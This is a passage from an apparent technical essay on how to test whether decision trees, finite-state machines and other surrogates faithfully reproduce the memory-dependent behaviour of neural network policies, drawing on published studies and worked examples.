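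Errors are rarely independent, however. An error rate of 1% means an average of two errors per 200-step run. If every run has exactly two errors, no run matches throughout, but if all the errors fall in one run out of a hundred, 99% of the runs match. The same agreement per step is therefore compatible with almost any proportion of matching runs, so one has to measure both.

If both policies are deterministic and chance events in the environment are the same, match(T) is the same whether the network or the surrogate acts, because both produce the same history until they first disagree. However, match(T) counts a single harmless disagreement as much as a complete failure. Recording the step of the first disagreement and the number of later ones gives more information.

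Errors often cluster because of mistakes in memory. Under the odd-or-even rule, for example, each positive test switches treatment on or off. Suppose a surrogate has the right two memory states and the right action for each, but has a 1% chance at each step of moving to the wrong one. Every later action is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. Its agreement with the original network averages only 62% over 200 steps and falls to about 51% by the end, hardly better than guessing. If the surrogate instead kept its memory correctly and chose the wrong action at 1% of steps, agreement would stay at 99%.

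A surrogate's error does less damage under the three-test rule. If the surrogate misreads a positive test as negative, it gets at most three actions wrong, because the test stops mattering after that. How long an error lasts depends on the rule, and a surrogate's average agreement in short test episodes can greatly overstate its agreement in long ones.

To find out whether a surrogate's errors come from its memory updates or its action rule, one can reset its memory to the correct state before each step and measure agreement again. If the errors disappear, they came from the memory updates. This test is possible for the machines of Koul and colleagues because their encoder turns the network's hidden state directly into a machine state.

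### The network's histories and the surrogate's own

When a surrogate chooses the actions, it can reach histories that the network never produces, as the tree that repeats the previous action after a negative test did. A full evaluation therefore measures agreement in both the network's episodes and the surrogate's. For the surrogate's episodes, this means running the network on each history to find the action it would have taken, as in DAgger.

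*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) tests surrogates of interacting language models at four levels. First, the surrogate has to fit a second, independent set of data from the same conditions. Second, it has to predict behavior in conditions that were absent from its training. Third, the situations that the interacting models generate for themselves have to resemble the training data, and the most similar training examples have to agree about what the model does. Fourth, the surrogate has to predict new runs of the interacting models. The resemblance check is also useful for policies because it can warn that a surrogate will soon have to act after histories unlike any in its data.

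Testing only on the surrogate's own episodes would also be a mistake. In the Atari game Breakout, a player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues' machine for this game did not press it, so the game timed out. When tested on the network's games, the missing press would be a brief disagreement among thousands of correct actions. But the machine's own games never reach the second board, so they cannot show whether it would have played that board correctly.

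The loss in score was large. The ranges in this table cover four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Original network | Machine before fine-tuning | Machine after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 773 | 25 to 85 | 377 to 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365 to 520 | 1,040 to 1,430 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 to 98 | 97 to 100 |
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |

Even the best machines lost 45% of the score in Breakout and 21% in Space Invaders. Minimization did not change the scores, so the loss occurred earlier. Koul and colleagues traced it to rare but important situations in which the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs poorly. Training on average error gives such situations little weight. Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the recorded episodes to increase variety, but this was evidently not enough.

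If the fire button matters at one step in 5,000, a surrogate that gets that step wrong loses only 0.02 percentage points of agreement, which is easy to miss in a table of results. Reporting agreement separately for each action and each phase of the task helps reveal such errors. VIPER's weights address the same problem during training, but they depend on reward, so they give no extra weight to a rare use of memory that doesn't affect the return.

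The perfect score in Pong is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game is deterministic and quite different accounts of the network's memory fit equally well.

### Pairs of histories with the same present

The definition of temporal dependence suggests a more direct test. Collect pairs of histories, h and h′, that are equally long and end in the same observation but have different pasts. Run the network and the surrogate on both, and calculate two scores:

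- **Distinction:** Among the pairs where the network's two actions differ, the share for which the surrogate gives the network's action after both histories.
- **Constancy:** Among the pairs where the network's two actions are the same, the share for which the surrogate's two actions are also the same.

A surrogate will have low distinction if it fails to respond to past events that affect the network's decisions, and low constancy if it responds to past events that don't. A single combined score could hide low distinction, because a surrogate with no memory always has perfect constancy.

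Here are the scores for four surrogates of the medical network. Each surrogate treats if any of the tests it uses is positive. The pairs are randomly chosen histories that end in a negative test, and 20% of tests are positive.

| Tests used by the surrogate | Agreement at all steps | Distinction | Constancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current test | 71.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Last two | 87.2% | 55.6% | 88.1% |
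| Last three | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last four | 89.8% | 80.0% | 75.7% |

The surrogates with two and four tests agree with the network almost equally often, but the paired scores show that they make different errors. The two-test surrogate is wrong on nearly half of the pairs in which the past changes the network's action, while the four-test surrogate more often changes its action when the network does not.

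Random pairs still give common histories more weight than rare ones. One can avoid this by starting from a history in which every test is negative and changing a single past test to positive. The network's action changes if that test was one or two steps ago, but not if it was three or more. The two-test surrogate fails only at a delay of two steps, and the four-test surrogate only at a delay of three. Scoring each delay separately therefore shows where a surrogate is wrong, no matter how rare positive tests are in practice. For rules that depend on combinations of events, one also needs pairs that differ in two or more past inputs.

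*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar pairs to test whether a network that generates sequences has learned the rules behind them. The network should allow the same set of continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state of a known finite automaton, and different sets after two that lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why testing single steps is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, makes a valid move as long as no column is full, which is true in more than 99% of states when the grid has 1,000 rows. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the turns they predicted were valid, but the street map implied by their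 predictions contained impossible streets, and their navigation broke down when a detour forced them off the planned route.

A surrogate can be tested in the same way, with the original network in place of the known automaton. Finite-state machines also allow a more targeted test, which is to find histories that the machine treats as equivalent and check whether the network does too. For example, the two-state medical machine that never stops treating is in the same state after "positive" as after "positive, negative, negative". The L* table showed that the network treats after both histories, but that its decisions differ after one more negative test.

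Finding the pairs is a practical difficulty. If only a few observations are possible, recordings may contain enough pairs. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so one usually has to edit earlier observations in a recording, as Yin and colleagues did with their robot's video. A recurrent network must then be rerun on the whole edited history, because changing a recorded observation does not by itself update the hidden state.

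If the history includes the policy's own actions, we also have to decide whether to update the actions that follow an edit. Suppose we change the test two steps ago from negative to positive. If we let the network choose its actions again, it treats at that step and the next. A surrogate that copies the previous action will then treat at the current step too, matching the network but for the wrong reason. If we keep the recorded "do not treat" actions, the surrogate withholds treatment while the network treats. Letting the network choose again stays closer to histories that could really occur, while keeping the recorded actions separates the effect of the tests from that of the actions. It seems best to run both versions.

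*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies a related test to written explanations of a policy. The test turns each explanation into predictions about what the policy would do in altered states, then runs the policy in those states and counts the correct predictions. The benchmark has 41 scenarios. Because the predictions come from the explanation itself, an explanation that makes only a few simple claims may get an easier test. Testing every surrogate on the same pairs of histories avoids this problem.

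### Histories unlike the training data

Two policies can behave identically on a task but differently once the task changes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker to find every situation each network could reach and its probability, so they could compare behaviour exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. Of these networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

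Gross and colleagues then gave five of these 82 networks more jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The figures are probabilities of completing all the jobs. These policies have no memory, but the same limitation applies to surrogates that do. A surrogate that agrees perfectly with the original network over whole trajectories in one environment may still differ from it in another, and further testing in the first environment cannot show whether it does.

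For policies with memory, an obvious change is to lengthen the history. Weiss and colleagues scored their extracted automata separately on sequences of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 symbols. Even models with similar training can differ greatly in how well they handle longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues trained controllers to imitate a known procedure on inputs of at most five symbols. Some were still exactly right at 500 symbols, the longest length tested, while others were exactly right only up to six.

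A surrogate that is more accurate than the original network on long histories is less faithful to it on those histories. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that automata extracted from small recurrent networks were sometimes more accurate than those networks on sequences longer than the training data. This is probably because an automaton can apply a rule indefinitely, while small errors build up in a network's hidden state. Someone who wants to know when the network will fail should compare the automaton's outputs with the network's rather than with the correct answers.

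Conversely, fidelity can stay the same while the surrogate's performance relative to the network's changes. *"Faithful to What?"* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts house prices in California. The fidelity score was about 0.65 both on ordinary data and on the 10% of homes in the highest-income areas. On ordinary data, the surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 larger than the network's, but in the high-income areas it was 0.086 smaller. A surrogate's success on a new task therefore can't replace measuring its fidelity there.

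### Repeated fits

A surrogate may also change when it is refitted with different data or another random seed. In the medical example with 2% positive tests, only the oldest of the last three tests would be positive in about ten of 500 recorded steps. If each leaf must contain at least ten examples, a tree that has already split on the two newer tests has a roughly even chance of also splitting on the oldest. One could detect this instability by fitting trees to several independent sets of episodes and recording which delays each tree uses, as well as its agreement with the original network.

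Hudák and colleagues repeated training and extraction with ten random seeds, and their results give an idea of how much extraction can vary. In a maze task, two extraction methods had almost the same average value, 8.52 and 8.54. But the middle half of the results spanned 0.10 for Alergia and 0.47 for the surrogate network, compared with 0.03 for the original networks. Most of the larger spread probably came from the extraction, since the original networks hardly varied. On a harder task with many possible environments, Alergia was less stable than the surrogate network.

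Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained each original network with three random seeds and fitted each surrogate with three more, giving nine combinations. This design can separate differences between networks from differences between fits to the same network. Only the differences between fits matter for judging whether an explanation is reliable, because two networks may really use the past differently.

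Networks that make similar predictions may still need different explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that retrained networks with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different inputs, and that the random initial weights had the largest effect. Such differences appeared even among the 82 taxi networks of Gross and colleagues, which all behaved identically. When the inputs were ranked by how much a small change in each would affect the output, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third for some networks, and the order was reversed for others.

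This ambiguity affects surrogates too. If several trees agree perfectly with the network but use different past inputs, we cannot tell from the recordings which tree is right. To find out, we need pairs of histories in which those inputs no longer vary together. A stable surrogate can also be wrong. In the medical recording where temperature happened to predict every treatment, each new fit might find the same incorrect temperature rule.

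### Size and fidelity

A larger surrogate can usually match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. For the medical rule, finite-state controllers with fixed transitions and one, two or three memory nodes can agree with the network as often as trees with windows of one, two or three tests. When 2% of tests are positive, someone who wants the smallest controller with at least 98% agreement would choose two nodes and conclude that the network ignores the oldest test. A limit on size tends to remove the uses of memory that matter at the fewest steps. For studying temporal dependence, it makes more sense to set a minimum for distinction at each delay and then find the smallest surrogate that meets it.

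More flexible rules can improve the trade-off. The surrogates of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues split on weighted sums of several inputs and use a linear formula for the action in each region. On nine control tasks, they were usually much smaller than ordinary decision trees and earned at least as much reward. But a weighted sum of position, speed and angle is harder to understand than a threshold on one of them, and a parameter count doesn't fully capture this difficulty. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to rate interpretability and left a study with people for later. Their explanations also cover only the current state, so the results don't show how the trade-off works when a policy uses memory.

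The largest comparison is the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, who produced about 40,000 imitations of neural policies in 16 environments. The imitations were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that split on combinations of inputs, and small neural networks. To compare them, Kohler and colleagues translated each one into a plain Python program without hidden library functions. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole program.

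No type of surrogate was best on every task. Small neural networks offered the best combination of reward and readability in a lunar-landing task, and trees did in Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs, no surrogate earned enough reward to count as solving the task. Only the more readable programs solved Pong, so simpler surrogates did not always perform worse.

Every imitation in the benchmark chooses its action from the current state alone, so the benchmark does not cover memory. It scores imitations on reward, speed and size, but not on how often they agree with their networks. The results still suggest that adding memory through a window would slow the imitations down. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was by far the most important of the environment features they examined for predicting how long a program took to choose an action, and a window of ten observations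 has ten times as many inputs. A program that loops through a growing history would also need a different measure, because its translated version would get longer during the episode.

### Readable policies or surrogates

If the policy is itself a readable model, there is no other network it must be faithful to. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, showing on a pendulum task that converting a trained network into a tree can lose much of its reward. Their method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary decision tree by reinforcement learning from the start, so the tree that earns the reward during training is the one the reader sees. The tree uses rounding to make definite yes-or-no decisions. To adjust the tests behind those decisions, the program computes gradients as if the rounding were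 absent, the same shortcut that Koul and colleagues used for their autoencoders.

Marton and colleagues report that these trees have about 50 nodes on average and perform about as well as neural networks on most of their tasks. They contrast this size with VIPER's trees of around 1,000 nodes, which is a little unfair because VIPER's trees were mainly for formal verification. Training a tree directly is difficult because changing a question near the root can send many states down a different branch. Marton and colleagues address this by collecting more experience before each update as training proceeds.

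The approach has not solved the problem of memory. SYMPOL's trees use only the current state, and Pace and colleagues had trouble training a recurrent tree with constant memories even on the three-test rule. Of the 54 works on readable policies in Saulières's survey, 20 concern policies built from simpler sub-policies, and only 12 of those focus on interpretability.

A surrogate is unavoidable if the network is already in use. A hospital that wants to know why its network made a particular treatment decision last year learns nothing from a new tree that would have made a different one. Imitating a network can also produce a good readable policy more easily than training one from scratch, as Hirota and colleagues found on the lunar lander task.

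One objection to surrogates is that a good one makes the network unnecessary. If the surrogate earns the same reward, it could replace the network, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest for their rules. If it earns less, the network must be doing something that the surrogate leaves out. For tasks where the current state is enough, I find no good answer to this objection, except that a replacement would have to be tested and approved.

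The objection is weaker for policies with memory, because an incomplete surrogate can still be correct on a narrow question. A two-node controller that agrees with the medical network at 87.2% of steps would be a poor replacement for it, but the controller correctly predicts that a positive test one step ago leads to treatment now. Running the network on two histories that differ only in that test confirms the prediction, regardless of the controller's other errors.
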